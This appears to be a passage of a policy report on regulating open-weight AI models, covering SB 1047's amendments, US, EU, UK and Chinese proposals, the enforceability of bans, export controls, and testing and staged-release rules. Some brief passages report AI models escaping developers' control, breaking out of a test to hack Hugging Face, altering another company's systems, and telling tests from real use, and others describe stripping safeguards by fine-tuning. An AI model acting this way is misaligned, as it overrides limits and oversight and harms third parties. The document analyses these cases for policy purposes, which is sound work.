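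### Reasonable assurance and the first fine-tuning threshold

In the amended text of 5 June, the California Legislature replaced "reasonably exclude the possibility" with "provide reasonable assurance", and specified that this did not mean full or practical certainty. A developer could rely on good test results without ruling out every unlikely modification. The tests still had to include fine-tuning by experts trying to bring out a dangerous capability. OpenAI did similar testing on gpt-oss a year later.

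The June text also let a developer claim the exemption if its model was no more capable in general than one that was already exempt, or than a smaller model that clearly had no hazardous capability. This would have avoided much repeated testing. But general capability is a poor guide to particular dangers, as the protein models show, and a mistake about one model could also have exempted every weaker one.

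Wiener further narrowed the bill by requiring that the computation used in training also cost more than $100 million. The amended bill no longer included the clause about models with similar performance. These changes reassured universities and small companies but exempted models that reached the same ability for less money.

Two further changes mattered more to open developers. The duty to be able to shut a model down now applied only to copies held by the developer or by the operator of a computing cluster, so developers did not have to be able to shut down copies that other people had downloaded to their own computers. A copy fine-tuned with more than 25% of the computation used to train the original now counted as a new model rather than a derivative, and whoever fine-tuned it became responsible for it.

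For a model trained with 10²⁶ operations, an outsider would have had to use 2.5 × 10²⁵ operations to modify it before responsibility passed to them, far more than a cheap alteration like Dolphin's requires. A model cheaply altered to write malware would therefore still have legally been the original developer's derivative. A company would have become a developer in its own right if it spent tens of millions of dollars turning the model into a better medical one.

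### Reasonable care, $10 million and the veto

In August, Wiener replaced "reasonable assurance" with "reasonable care", the ordinary standard in negligence law. Nathan Calvin, a lawyer at the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, which co-sponsored the bill, explained in *SB 1047 August 15 Author Amendments Overview* that this means the care a reasonable person would have taken in the same situation. The amendments also removed the exemption, so every developer of a covered model had the same duties. They had to assess what the model could do, test for the risks of later modification, and keep records detailed enough for outsiders to repeat the tests.

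The bill would still have barred developers from making a covered model available if there was an "unreasonable risk" that the model or a derivative would cause or materially enable a critical harm. In judging whether a developer had taken reasonable care, a court would have considered the quality of its safety protocol, how faithfully it had followed the protocol, how thoroughly it had investigated the risks, and how its precautions compared with those of companies making similarly powerful models. This last factor could have counted against open developers if the court compared them with closed developers, which can monitor their users.

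Under the final text, a developer would not be responsible for harm caused by information that an ordinary person could reasonably get elsewhere. Calvin says this exception would not protect a developer whose model pieced together obscure virology papers for someone who wanted to make a bioweapon, because only a specialist could have done that unaided. The text also excluded harm that the developer's model had not materially enabled. For example, the original developer would not be responsible for an altered copy if a criminal could just as easily have built a dangerous model from scratch.

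The fine-tuning threshold became a fixed amount. Someone who altered a covered model counted as a developer only if they used at least 3 × 10²⁵ operations and those operations cost more than $10 million. State officials could later change the number of operations but not the dollar figure. Calvin presents this as a protection for open-source development. It would have protected people who modify models, since hardly any of them spend that much, but it would have done less for people who publish them. Maiwald and colleagues restored a protein model's missing knowledge for less than $80, and the threshold was more than 125,000 times that amount. The original developer would have remained responsible for almost every altered copy, subject to the limits on what counted as a critical harm.

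The change affected very large models differently, by lowering the threshold at which responsibility would have moved to the modifier. For a model trained with 10²⁷ operations, the threshold fell from 2.5 × 10²⁶ operations in the June text to about an eighth of that in the August text.

This part was poorly drafted. The final definition of a derivative covers copies fine-tuned with no more than 3 × 10²⁵ operations, "the cost of which" exceeds $10 million. Read literally, it would exclude a copy fine-tuned for $80, along with nearly every other altered model in circulation. Calvin's explanation suggests that the drafters meant the dollar figure only to mark the point at which a modifier became a developer. A court might have corrected the error, but the developer of an open-weight model could have argued that the legislature had exempted it from responsibility for the copies that worried the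 bill's supporters.

| Version | Standard for the developer | When responsibility for a fine-tuned copy passed to the modifier | Main effect on open release |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 2024 | "Reasonably exclude the possibility" of a hazardous capability, or accept further duties | No threshold | Those duties included safeguards that users could not remove |
| June 2024 | Give "reasonable assurance", or accept further duties | Above 25% of the original computation | No need to be able to shut down copies on strangers' computers |
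| August 2024 | Take "reasonable care" | At 3 × 10²⁵ operations costing over $10 million | Fines only after harm or an imminent threat |

Fines for breaking the main duties could have reached 10% of the cost of the computation used in training, and 30% for a repeated violation. The attorney general could have sought them only if the violation had caused death, injury, property damage or theft, or posed an imminent threat to public safety. Misjudging a risk would not by itself have led to a fine, which answers much of Ng's complaint about holding toolmakers to a guarantee. But this also weakened the bill as a precaution, because by the time anyone had been harmed, the weights would have been on other people's computers.

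Few companies could have violated SB 1047 at first. Meta reported using about 3.8 × 10²⁵ operations to train Llama 3.1 405B, its largest open model of 2024, which is well under half the bill's threshold. The bill was aimed at the next generation of models, and its opponents were mostly arguing about how it would restrict them.

Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047 on 29 September 2024 for reasons other than open weights. His main objection was that the bill selected models by size and cost and ignored how people would use them, so it could give the public a false sense of security while smaller, specialised models became just as dangerous. The bill would not have covered the protein models in Maiwald and colleagues' experiment, or any image model that runs on a laptop, because they are far too small. Newsom's objection supports adding rules for small dangerous models, but it does not show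 that large ones should go untested.

California passed a milder law in 2025 that requires developers of the most advanced models to publish safety frameworks, and New York and Illinois have adopted the same requirement.

### Federal advice to monitor open models

President Biden's October 2023 executive order on AI had already defined a "dual-use foundation model" as a large general model that posed a serious risk to security or public health, or that "could be easily modified" to pose one. A model met the definition even if it had safeguards to prevent users from misusing it. Developers of such models only had to report their training plans, security measures and test results to the government. The order set the reporting threshold at 10²⁶ operations for most models and 10²³ for those trained mainly on biological sequences, and this lower threshold would have partly met Newsom's objection.

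So the same property can reasonably trigger a duty to report a model but not a ban on it. Reporting is a small burden for the developer, and users lose nothing. If the definition covers many harmless models, a reporting rule creates some unnecessary paperwork for the government, while a ban would take those models away from everyone.

The order also asked the Commerce Department to advise on models with widely available weights. The department's NTIA published its answer in July 2024, while SB 1047 was before the California Assembly. It recommended that the government not restrict the release of weights for the time being, but collect and evaluate evidence about the risks and be ready to act if they grew, possibly by restricting releases. NTIA considered the marginal risk and found too little evidence either to justify restrictions then or to rule them out permanently.

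This was a risk-threshold rule that didn't specify the threshold. Given the models of 2024, the advice looks sound, and OpenAI's later tests of gpt-oss support it. But monitoring can prevent harm only if officials notice a dangerous ability before someone publishes a model that has it. Closed models may give them some warning, but the warning is useful only if somebody has the authority to act on it. President Trump revoked Biden's order in January 2025, and the new administration's AI Action Plan, published that July, encouraged developers to release open-weight models.

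### European duties for open models and their modifiers

The European Union's AI Act, in force since August 2024, imposes fewer duties on developers of open models, within limits. The developer of a general-purpose model normally has to prepare technical documents for regulators and for companies that build on the model, but is exempt if it publishes the weights and other basic information under a free and open-source licence. The licence must allow people to use, modify and distribute the model, so the exemption favours models that the modifiability rule would penalise.

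The exemption does not apply to a model with *systemic risk*, the Act's term for the possibility of large-scale harm from the most capable models. The Act presumes this risk in any model whose training took more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of SB 1047's figure. Whether the model is open or closed, its developer must test it (including with simulated attacks), reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the model against theft. Protection against theft matters only until the developer publishes the weights. Reporting incidents is harder for the developer of an open model, which may have to rely on news reports to learn of misuse.

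A voluntary code of practice, published in July 2025, gives developers one way to show that they comply. It calls for safeguards robust enough to resist attacks such as harmful fine-tuning, given how the developer plans to release the model. If regulators took this to mean that safeguards must survive any fine-tuning, no capable open model could pass, since researchers have yet to produce such a safeguard. But the code aims to keep the overall risk acceptable, so the developer of an open model can argue, using tests like OpenAI's, that even a fully altered copy would add little to what attackers already have.

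Under the European Commission's July 2025 guidelines, a person who modifies a model generally takes on a developer's duties when the modification uses more than a third of the computation that went into the original. For a model trained with 3 × 10²⁵ operations, the modification would have to use more than 10²⁵. Dolphin's fine-tuning came to roughly a thousandth of the European threshold.

Gomes criticises this gap, and the criticism is fair if the aim is to catch people who remove safeguards. But the threshold works reasonably well for identifying who has made something close to a new model and can be expected to document it. A small firm that adapts an open model for Estonian customer service does not have to meet the same obligations as Google. Someone who removes a model's refusals at home would be unlikely to file the documents anyway, and is a matter for the criminal law.

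Since August 2026 the Commission has been able to fine developers up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. It can also order them to restrict, withdraw or recall a model. For an open model, such an order could only stop the developer from distributing it further, so preventing harm depends mostly on the tests before release.

### Britain's offence for abuse-image generators

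British ministers took a narrower approach to image models in the Crime and Policing Bill, which they introduced in February 2025. The bill contains an offence of making, adapting, possessing or supplying a tool for generating images of child sexual abuse, with a maximum sentence of five years in prison. The offence covers programs and electronic information "made or adapted" for that use, so it depends on the tool's purpose.

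The wording suits the way offenders work. The ordinary image model that an illustrator uses is legal because nobody made it for abuse. Possessing a small add-on file trained on abuse images is an offence, even if the person has never generated anything, so police who find one on a suspect's computer don't have to connect it with a particular picture. Earlier British law already prohibited the images, whether or not a real child appeared in them, but offenders could trade the tools for making them.

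The approach also has drawbacks. A developer who publishes a general image model without safeguards, knowing roughly what some people will do with it, commits no offence under this wording if the model was not made or adapted for abuse. Britain's law on hacking tools is broader as written, because it extends to suppliers who believe their tool is likely to be used in a crime.

Under the older law on images, developers risked committing a crime if they tested whether their models could produce abuse imagery. In November 2025 the government proposed an amendment that would let authorised developers and child-protection organisations such as the IWF run these tests under safeguards. The amendment would add the testing part of a risk-threshold rule to a purpose rule, but a model's release would not depend on the results.

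Lawmakers could draft this offence easily because an abuse-image generator has no lawful use, and hardly anyone loses anything if it disappears. An offence of making or adapting a model "for malware" would need exceptions for security staff, like those in the Budapest Convention, and someone would have to decide whether a particular abliterated copy of GLM-5.3 was meant for crime or for security work.

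### Chinese models and the dispute of summer 2026

The American debate revived in June 2026. An executive order at the start of the month set up voluntary federal reviews of new frontier models, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). Days later, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, published a draft of the Great American AI Act. The draft would have required developers of frontier models to disclose information and report serious safety incidents, provided for independent organisations to verify what they did, and blocked some state rules for three years, according to Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*. A safety group complained that the draft did too little about the dangers of advanced AI. Obernolte's name is also on the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026),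 a bill dated 22 July whose full title refers to federal oversight, transparency, independent evaluation and reporting.

Neither the order nor the draft was mainly about open weights. The release of Kimi K3 in July made them central to the debate. Reports of possible restrictions on American companies' use of Chinese models followed, as did Nvidia's letter defending open weights and Anthropic's statement that it wanted mandatory testing rather than a ban.

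Neither Nvidia nor Anthropic argued for the modifiability rule. Their positions conflict over testing, because a test is of little use unless someone can block the release of a model that fails. The letter's signatories had reason to fear how strict the government would make the passing standard. A regulator measuring marginal risk would probably have passed gpt-oss in 2025 but might have hesitated over K3.

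In August, press reports described a voluntary White House framework for reviewing frontier models that would exempt American open models. The exemption makes sense as industrial policy, since it would spare American developers a delay that their Chinese competitors might not face. But it is hard to defend on safety grounds, because nobody can recall an open model once it is released, which makes testing before release most valuable for these models.

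China's government was meanwhile deciding how much of its companies' technology should leave the country. In October it published draft controls that would put conditions on some transfers but still allow open release. It wanted to keep valuable technology at home at least as much as it wanted to prevent misuse.

### The Senate talks of September 2026

By September 2026, senators were negotiating a bill that would turn voluntary review into a legal duty. Rozen (2026), in *US Senate negotiators consider requiring AI firms to mitigate known major risks*, reported on 11 September that it would make companies responsible for designing safe products and involve the federal courts. Under this *duty of care*, companies would have to design their products with the goal of preventing catastrophic risks. Stan (2026), in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, adds that the government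 could block the release of models it judged unsafe, and that developers could challenge those decisions in federal court. The bill would also override state AI laws.

The negotiators were Senate Majority Leader John Thune and Senate Commerce Committee chair Ted Cruz, both Republicans, and Democratic senator Amy Klobuchar. Cruz said they were working on catastrophic risks involving biological or nuclear threats. Klobuchar wanted to require developers to work with government experts to verify and test their models. The negotiators had not agreed on how much power the government should have, and they published no text.

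The bill was to cover models with the most advanced capabilities, and the companies named as having them were Google, Anthropic and OpenAI, whose leading models are all closed. If the final text had defined "most advanced" by comparison with the current leaders, an open model several months behind them might never have qualified for examination, even if it matched a model that the government had thought dangerous enough to examine half a year earlier. A fixed measure of capability would avoid this, but it would cover more models every year.

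Supporters of regulation thought the plans left too much to the companies. On 16 September, Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) and other groups, including Consumer Reports and the Future of Life Institute, wrote to the Senate asking for binding government standards, mandatory independent audits, and freedom for states to pass stronger laws. None of these demands singled out open models. The groups' main evidence was that summer's incidents, in which models that companies were testing or running themselves had escaped from their developers' control.

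Everett and Gold (2026) reported in *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate* that the talks had stalled by the end of the month, and it was unclear whether the senators could even introduce a bill before the November election.

### The SAFE AI Act and its rivals

The next proposal came from the House, where Democrats Sara Jacobs and Don Beyer and Republican Celeste Maloy published an outline of the SAFE AI Act on 19 November. It included safety frameworks, incident reporting, civil penalties and what Jacobs called "targeted emergency authority to stop dangerous models" when they posed a serious and immediate danger (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs' *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026)). Under the outline, states could adopt stronger protections. The sponsors released a discussion draft on 2 December, according to Targeted News Service.

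Critics say the draft bill would require a licence to publish a model and make developers liable for versions that other people fine-tune. If both claims were true, the bill would come closer to the modifiability rule than anything since the early drafts of SB 1047.

The claim about licensing better fits Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act. Hashim and colleagues compare that bill with the SAFE AI Act and a revised FRONTIER Act, which Trahan now sponsors without Obernolte. All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department and have advanced models evaluated, but only the MONITOR Act would make release depend on prior approval. Under the SAFE AI Act, government evaluators would work inside AI companies and test models before deployment, the models would have to meet federal safety standards, and the Commerce Secretary could block a release that seemed unacceptably dangerous.

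Legally, a developer that needs a licence must wait for the government's approval, while one subject only to a power to block may release a model that meets the standards unless the government intervenes. The difference matters to a small open developer that can't wait months for an answer. It would also matter in court if judges decided that weights are speech, because a licence is a clearer case of prior restraint. In practice, the two could have similar effects. If the federal standards required safeguards that survived fine-tuning, no capable open model would meet them, and the critics would be right about the bill's effect even though it contained no licence.

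The claim about fine-tuned versions has less support. Hashim and colleagues describe the bill's liability rule as covering unintended actions that a developer's models take against third parties. The obvious example is the OpenAI models that broke out of a test and hacked Hugging Face. When a stranger deliberately trains a model to write malware, at least the stranger intends the result. A harder case would be an altered copy that did something neither the developer nor the stranger intended. Whether the original developer should be liable would then depend on whether the copy is still its model. To settle that question, drafts of SB 1047 used first a percentage and then a $10 million threshold. Leaving it to the courts would worry open developers more than closed ones, since open developers cannot know how many altered copies of their models exist.

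FRONTIER is the mildest of the three bills. It would set no binding federal safety standards and, like MONITOR, would rely on independent organisations for testing. None of the three would override stronger state laws, whereas the June draft and the Senate plan would both have overridden at least some of them. Hashim and colleagues also say MONITOR would in effect formalise what the Trump administration already does. If so, federal review had moved in six months from an offer developers could decline to something close to a condition on release, before Congress had voted on any of these bills.

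The SAFE AI Act covers the development of models as well as their release. Under it, the Commerce Department's testing centre, CAISI, could require companies to limit how fast their models' capabilities grow and to keep humans meaningfully involved in developing them. These powers target AI that speeds up its own development inside a company, which is a danger whether or not anyone publishes the weights.

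The timetable may be the bill's greatest difficulty for open models. The Commerce Secretary could issue emergency orders almost at once, but an order works on an open model only if it arrives before the developer publishes the file. Most of the bill's other measures would take effect only after 18 months, so even if Congress had passed the draft on the day it appeared, the standards would not have applied until June 2028. If open models stay 4 to 7 months behind closed ones in hacking ability, then by July 2027, nearly a year before that date, anyone will be able to download a model that matches the best public closed models of December 2026.

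## Enforcing a ban, and narrower rules for the same danger

A ban on releasing an open model prevents harm only if it keeps the model from people who would misuse it, and only if they can't get something just as useful elsewhere. In *Responsibility follows control* (2026), Dries Buytaert, who founded the web-publishing project Drupal, would let a government block a release only on clear evidence that the model would make catastrophic harm much easier and that blocking it would "meaningfully reduce that danger". Whether a ban would reduce the danger depends on how far governments can enforce it when anyone can copy the model file.

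### From the developer to the user

A regulator might ban a model because someone could fine-tune it to write working malware. The ban is simple to enforce before release, when the weights sit on the servers of a known company that has money to lose and can't publish a model secretly. After release, the developer can delete only its own copy, and the regulator has to enforce the ban against everyone else who has one.

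Most people would look for the model on Hugging Face. The company is based in New York, so an American regulator could order it to take down the model and any altered versions. Exact copies are easy to find, because a host can compute a digital fingerprint from each file and compare it with those of banned files. Fine-tuning changes the fingerprint, so altered copies are harder to spot. Developers can also embed identifying signals in the weights, but according to the *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, these are harder to maintain in an open model than in a closed one.

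Other copies, called mirrors, would appear on foreign sites and on file-sharing networks that have no central server to shut down. In February 2023, Meta offered the weights of its first Llama model only to approved researchers. About a week later somebody posted them on a file-sharing network, and Meta's takedown requests did not remove every copy. Alibaba's ModelScope, a Chinese site similar to Hugging Face, would have no duty to obey an American order.

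Cloud companies are easier to reach, but not all of them know which models their customers run. Manhattan Institute's *An American Answer to China's Open AI Models* points out that Amazon, Microsoft and specialist firms such as Together AI and Fireworks run open models for their customers. These companies know which model they are running and could drop a banned one immediately. A company that only rents out processors usually doesn't look at what its customers run on them. To enforce a ban, it would have to inspect their work or make them declare it, and a hospital processing patient records on rented machines would have good reason to object.

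A legislature can also target users by making it a crime to possess a banned model, as Britain's bill does for abuse-image generators. But police would usually find a private copy only while investigating its owner for something else.

### Whether a ban stops only the law-abiding

The reporter Tony Peng thinks a ban would fail because published weights spread around the world within minutes. He argues that an American ban would stop legitimate companies and researchers from using the weights, while "bad actors abroad would simply download them". Truth on the Market adds that a ban would protect a small group of American firms from competition.

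In *US Government's AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models*, Mark MacCarthy (2026), who teaches technology policy at Georgetown University, quotes Peng and disagrees. He calls banning open models in general "a terrible idea" but wants the government to ban any that fail a safety assessment. He compares Peng's argument to the slogan that if guns are outlawed, only outlaws will have guns. Governments have banned guns anyway, with what he considers great benefits for public safety, and they also ban child sexual abuse imagery and copyright infringement. An attacker needs a site to download a large model from, or a cloud company to run it, and the main ones are subject to American law. A ban would push the model onto the dark web, where most companies and ordinary users would not look for it.

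The comparison with guns is weaker than it looks, because a ban makes guns scarcer and more expensive even for criminals, while one smuggled copy of a model could be duplicated for a whole country.

Illegal imagery is a better comparison, because people can copy it as easily as model weights. The Internet Watch Foundation's counts show that the law has not eliminated it, but the law keeps it off most ordinary websites and lets police arrest people who possess it. Hosts can delete every such image without asking what the owner wants it for. A banned programming model, however, would have thousands of lawful users, many of whom would already have copies and resent having to give them up.

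Piracy is probably the closest of MacCarthy's examples, and it supports both sides. Most people pay for films even though illegal copies are easy to find, but anyone determined to avoid paying can do so.

How much a ban achieves therefore depends on how many people it takes to do the harm. Suppose a ban deters 90% of the 10,000 people who would misuse a model. If each would have made fake sexual images of a classmate, the ban prevents about nine-tenths of the harm. If any one of them could cause a catastrophe, 1,000 people could still do it, and they are likely to be the most determined.

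### Large models and small ones

MacCarthy's argument works better for large models than for small ones. The memory a model needs is roughly

number of weights × bytes per weight.

A model with 7 billion weights, compressed to half a byte each, needs about 3.5 gigabytes of memory and runs on an ordinary laptop. A model with a trillion weights, compressed the same way, needs about 500 gigabytes, far more than a laptop has. Kimi K3's developer recommends running it on at least 64 specialised processors.

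A ransomware gang could afford to rent those processors. The estimate of $50 for nearly ten hours of fine-tuning implies a rate of about $5 an hour for each processor, so 64 of them would cost about $320 an hour, or $3,200 for ten hours. The rental matters mostly because the gang has to deal with a company that can ask who its customers are.

| Point of control | A model that runs on a laptop | A model that needs dozens of processors |
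|---|---|---|
| Developer, before release | An order can stop the release | An order can stop the release |
| Host | Removal deters casual users, but copies spread easily | Removal deters more people, because few keep such large files |
| Cloud company | The user doesn't need one | The company can identify the customer or refuse to run the model |
| User | Police rarely find the copy | The user needs conspicuous hardware or somebody else's service |

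After release, the host is the only useful checkpoint for the image models behind the best-documented harm. Checks there help because many offenders seem to want convenience. The people whose requests AI Forensics recorded used a public website, even though they could have run the models on their own machines.

The weak point of a ban on the largest models is that criminals could sell access to altered copies from countries with lax enforcement. Small models are also improving, so a ban that relied on cloud companies for enforcement would have to cover newer models before versions small enough to run at home appeared.

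### Export controls and foreign releases

American export law does little to restrict a model that anyone can download. Officials can put a foreign developer on the Entity List, so that American firms may need a licence to supply it, but this doesn't stop Americans from downloading its model. Truth on the Market explains that freely published software generally falls outside the export rules. An emergency order against the file itself would face a legal exemption for informational materials. Courts relied on that exemption when they blocked parts of the 2020 restrictions on TikTok. Restrictions on services and transactions have a better chance in court, and these again fall on hosts and cloud companies.

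In January 2025, the Biden administration tried to control the weights of closed models only. The *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), issued by the Commerce Department's export-control office, the Bureau of Industry and Security, required a licence to send the weights of the most advanced closed models abroad. Faegre Drinker gives the threshold as more than 10²⁶ training operations. The bureau said it was worried about theft, because stolen weights "can be copied and sent anywhere in the world instantaneously". It required no licence to export open weights, which it said was consistent with its general practice, and it cited NTIA's 2024 advice.

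So a company might have needed permission to store its model in a foreign data centre but not to publish the same model to the whole world. That is reasonable if the aim is to prevent theft, since nobody needs to steal a published model, but it makes much less sense if the aim is to keep the model's abilities from hostile governments. The rule was never properly tested, because on 13 May 2025, two days before companies had to comply, the Commerce Department announced that it was withdrawing the rule and told officials not to enforce it (Kirkland & Ellis, 2025). The earlier controls on chips stayed in force.

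The government first applied export controls to an AI model on 12 June 2026, according to Lawfare. It ordered Anthropic to deny all foreign nationals access to its closed models Fable 5 and Mythos 5, because someone might have found a way around the models' safeguards against hacking. Anthropic could not check its users' nationalities in real time, so it switched the models off for everyone. Harvard Law Review explains that lawyers still disagree about whether a company exports anything when a foreigner sends its model a question and gets a reply.

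The order shows how much more control a government has over a closed model, which one company can withdraw worldwide in a day. But the next day Z.ai released GLM-5.2, which anyone could download. The administration lifted the controls after nearly three weeks, once Anthropic had agreed to extra safeguards. Cody (2026), in *Why Washington's AI Export Control Couldn't Hold*, attributes the reversal partly to comparable models that people could get elsewhere. GLM-5.2 was weaker than Anthropic's models at hacking, but a customer who had just lost service might well have accepted it as a substitute.

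Export controls can do more before a foreign developer has a model to publish. *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* (Khawam, 2026) argues that such controls can still work if they target the right chokepoints. According to Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban* (2026), two of the three policies Amodei proposed instead of a ban are of this kind. One is tighter control of advanced chips and the machines that make them. The other is a crackdown on industrial-scale *distillation*, in which a developer trains its model on the answers of a stronger one. Anthropic says distillation can bring Chinese models to within a few months of American ones.

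Neither policy is fully effective. A White House adviser said in July 2026 that Moonshot had built Kimi K3 by distilling Anthropic's Fable, using restricted Nvidia servers that it accessed through Thailand. Anthropic has said that three Chinese laboratories, including Moonshot, collected more than 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. Truth on the Market, which recounts both allegations, also cites a study of American export rules from 2007. Those rules cut China's imports of the restricted goods in the short term but pushed Chinese firms to do more research and file more patents in the same technologies. Just Security likewise expects export controls to gain time but not to contain abilities that spread through open releases.

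If the most capable open models come from China, a country that wants dangerous ones tested before release needs China's agreement. MacCarthy thinks a narrow agreement on cyberattacks, biological weapons and loss of control is feasible, because the two governments already cooperate against child abuse networks and online scam centres. He would also require any developer selling in the American market to comply with American safety rules, whether its models are open or closed. The White House gave up that bargaining power in August when it exempted open models from review. A Chinese developer that earns nothing from American downloads would lose little from being shut out, but one that also sells access to its models might care more.

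An agreement on release would be easier to monitor than most arms control agreements, because a country can hide a stockpile but a developer can't publish a model in secret. Inspectors would find it harder to confirm that the developer had tested the model properly first. The agreement could start with few members, because the United States and China have most of the world's large AI clusters. In September 2026 the American government announced a dialogue with China on AI and a channel for discussing incidents. President Trump said in November that the two sides agreed on the need for some "joint guardrails", but he gave no details.

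### Narrower rules and how they fail

A government that doubts it can enforce a ban, or doesn't want one, can choose from several narrower rules.

| Rule | What triggers it | Who bears the burden | Main way it fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worst-case testing | Plans to release a capable model | The developer | Attackers later find better modifications than the testers tried |
| Lower thresholds for open models | Test results above a set level | The developer | Nobody has agreed on the level |
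| Staged release | Evidence gathered at each stage | The developer, and users who must wait | A rival publishes an equivalent model in the meantime |
| Antitrust safe harbour | A company's request for legal protection | The company that asks | Companies don't ask |
| Liability for modifiers | A harmful alteration | Whoever altered or republished the model | The person is anonymous or can't pay |
| DNA screening | A suspicious order | DNA suppliers and their customers | Some suppliers don't screen |

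### Testing the worst version, and where to set the limit

A rule on worst-case testing would require a developer to try altering its own model for harm before release, as OpenAI did with gpt-oss, and to show what the altered copy can do. In *A Safe Path to Open Weights*, the AI company Thinking Machines describes doing something similar with two open models, Inkling and Inkling-Small. It fine-tuned copies to comply with harmful requests, then tested them on hacking and on biological, chemical, radiological and nuclear weapons. The altered copies did about as well as existing open models, and the company published the original models' weights.

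This was a milder attack than OpenAI's. Thinking Machines reports training the copies to comply, but not training them to be better at biology or hacking, as OpenAI did. Both companies could say they had tested a modified model, so a law that required only that would leave a great deal to the developer. Transformer notes that DeepSeek and Alibaba released models of similar ability within weeks of gpt-oss without publishing comparable tests. A legal standard would have to specify at least:

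- how much money and computing power the testers must spend;
- whether they must add missing knowledge as well as remove refusals;
- which models or tools they must compare the result with;
- who checks their work.

The *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, which Z.ai wrote with the Chinese organisation Concordia AI, offers a way to set the testers' budget. It divides potential attackers into ordinary users, skilled developers with a single machine, professional teams, and organisations with resources like the developer's. The test should assume the strongest group, since everyone else can use any modified copies that group publishes. The framework also warns that advanced models increasingly distinguish tests from real use, so even a thorough test might understate what a model can do.

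The burden would fall hardest on small developers, but Quartz (2026) reports that Amodei's third proposal, mandatory testing of all sufficiently capable models, would exempt less capable models built by start-ups and universities. Such a law would also need to give the regulator a deadline to decide, especially if courts follow Vagle in treating a release licence as a possible restraint on speech.

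Anyone can remove an open model's safeguards, which is a good reason to test the model without them. Some people object that it also makes testing the safeguards pointless. MacCarthy gives the example of Meta's Muse Spark 1.1, a closed model. An outside testing company's configuration error let it get onto the internet during a security test, and it altered another company's systems. Meta plans to publish the weights of the next version, and MacCarthy sees no reason why that should excuse the new model from the same tests.

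The law would also have to set a limit that the model must stay under. Z.ai and Concordia AI want a lower limit for open models than for closed ones, and they sort models into three zones. The developer may publish a model in the green zone if even its maliciously altered versions pose a broadly acceptable risk. A yellow model gets a restricted or staged release, and a red one stays unpublished until the developer reassesses it.

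The framework doesn't put a number on any of these limits. It relies on an overall judgement of whether a society can withstand the harm, given the model's abilities, its likely attackers and where people will use it. Societies differ greatly in how much harm they can withstand, so a model that is tolerable for a country with well-defended hospitals may be intolerable for its neighbour. The developer can't release the weights openly in only one of them.

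The framework also recommends lighter checks for models well behind the best closed ones. That would save effort, but the limit for lighter checks would rise as the best closed models improve.

### Releasing a model in stages

Thinking Machines proposes that a developer widen access gradually, as evidence allows. A model might pass through these stages:

1. A limited group, including people who defend computer systems, uses the model on the developer's servers and fixes the weaknesses it finds. Anthropic did this with Claude Mythos Preview in a programme called Project Glasswing.
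2. The public uses the model on the developer's servers, where the developer can watch for patterns of misuse.
3. Customers fine-tune the model through a hosted service. They get much of the benefit of open weights, but the developer keeps the weights and can cut off a customer.
4. The developer publishes the weights, if the evidence supports it.

Vetted safety researchers could examine the weights privately during the earlier stages. The last stage, publishing the weights, is not automatic, but a model that seems too risky now could become safe enough to publish once defences have improved.

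Staging is valuable mainly because every step except the last is reversible. If customers misuse hosted fine-tuning, the developer can close their accounts. But careful attackers won't reveal themselves while they know the developer is watching, so seeing little misuse in the second stage is only weak evidence that there will be little in the fourth.

Thinking Machines admits that it hasn't decided what evidence should move a model to the next stage or how to measure whether society is ready. It also sells a hosted fine-tuning service, Tinker, so it would earn money from the third stage. Neither point makes the proposal wrong, but a law that copied it unchanged would let developers pass through the stages as quickly as they liked. Z.ai staged the release of GLM-5.3 and still published weights that Anthropic considers a major cyber risk.

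A legislature could set a minimum period instead. But if that period ended before foreign developers caught up, it might be long enough to repair software and still too short to build biological defences.

### A safe harbour, and liability for altered copies

The Manhattan Institute proposes rewarding companies that release tested open models. American AI companies want a *safe harbour* from antitrust law, a promise that the government won't treat their cooperation against security threats and theft as an illegal agreement between competitors. The institute would have the government grant it only to companies that commit to publishing capable open models on a predictable schedule, once those models pass independent risk evaluations. The policy is meant to reduce the market's reliance on Chinese models, and it assumes that more open models are good if someone has tested them.

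The antitrust protection covers only cooperation between companies, so it would not shield a developer from a lawsuit by a hospital if someone had used the developer's model to lock the hospital's files. Companies that don't need the protection could ignore the offer, as could any foreign developer. A promised release date also puts pressure on the evaluators to pass a model, because failing it would disappoint both the public and the company.

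Congress could offer a different safe harbour that limits the liability of developers who pass a test. This would reward testing and give open developers some certainty about their liability for altered copies they can't trace. But a developer who had passed would have little financial reason to look for dangers the test missed.

Buytaert would divide legal duties according to what each party controls. The developer would be responsible for training, testing and the decision to release, and the host for checking files and recording where a model came from. A firm that builds a product would be responsible for what the model can access and do in it, such as whether it can delete records without a person's approval. Users would be responsible for deliberate misuse. Road safety works this way, with separate rules for carmakers, drivers and the bars that serve drivers.

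This is a sensible way to handle accidents involving businesses, but it works less well against malware writers, whom the police may never find.

Liability may be most useful when it falls on whoever strips a large model's safeguards and publishes the result. Europe's rules and the drafts of SB 1047 mostly missed such people because they relied on measures of computation. A better rule would depend on what the person changed and whether they shared the result. It could require anyone who republishes an altered version of a very capable model to repeat the main safety tests. It should not punish a company whose ordinary fine-tuning accidentally weakened a model's refusals. An anonymous uploader could still ignore the testing requirement, so the hosting site would have to enforce it.

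### Screening orders for synthetic DNA

Someone who wants to build a virus from its genetic sequence usually has to buy the DNA. A screening rule requires the supplier to compare each order with the sequences of dangerous organisms. If an order matches, the supplier must check whether the customer has a legitimate reason, such as vaccine research, before making the DNA. The framework by Z.ai and Concordia AI lists mandatory screening among the measures that make a society more resilient.

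Screening works whether the attacker got help from an open model, a closed one or a textbook. It also doesn't restrict people who use models for other purposes. Most of the burden falls on the suppliers and on biologists who have to wait while somebody checks their orders.

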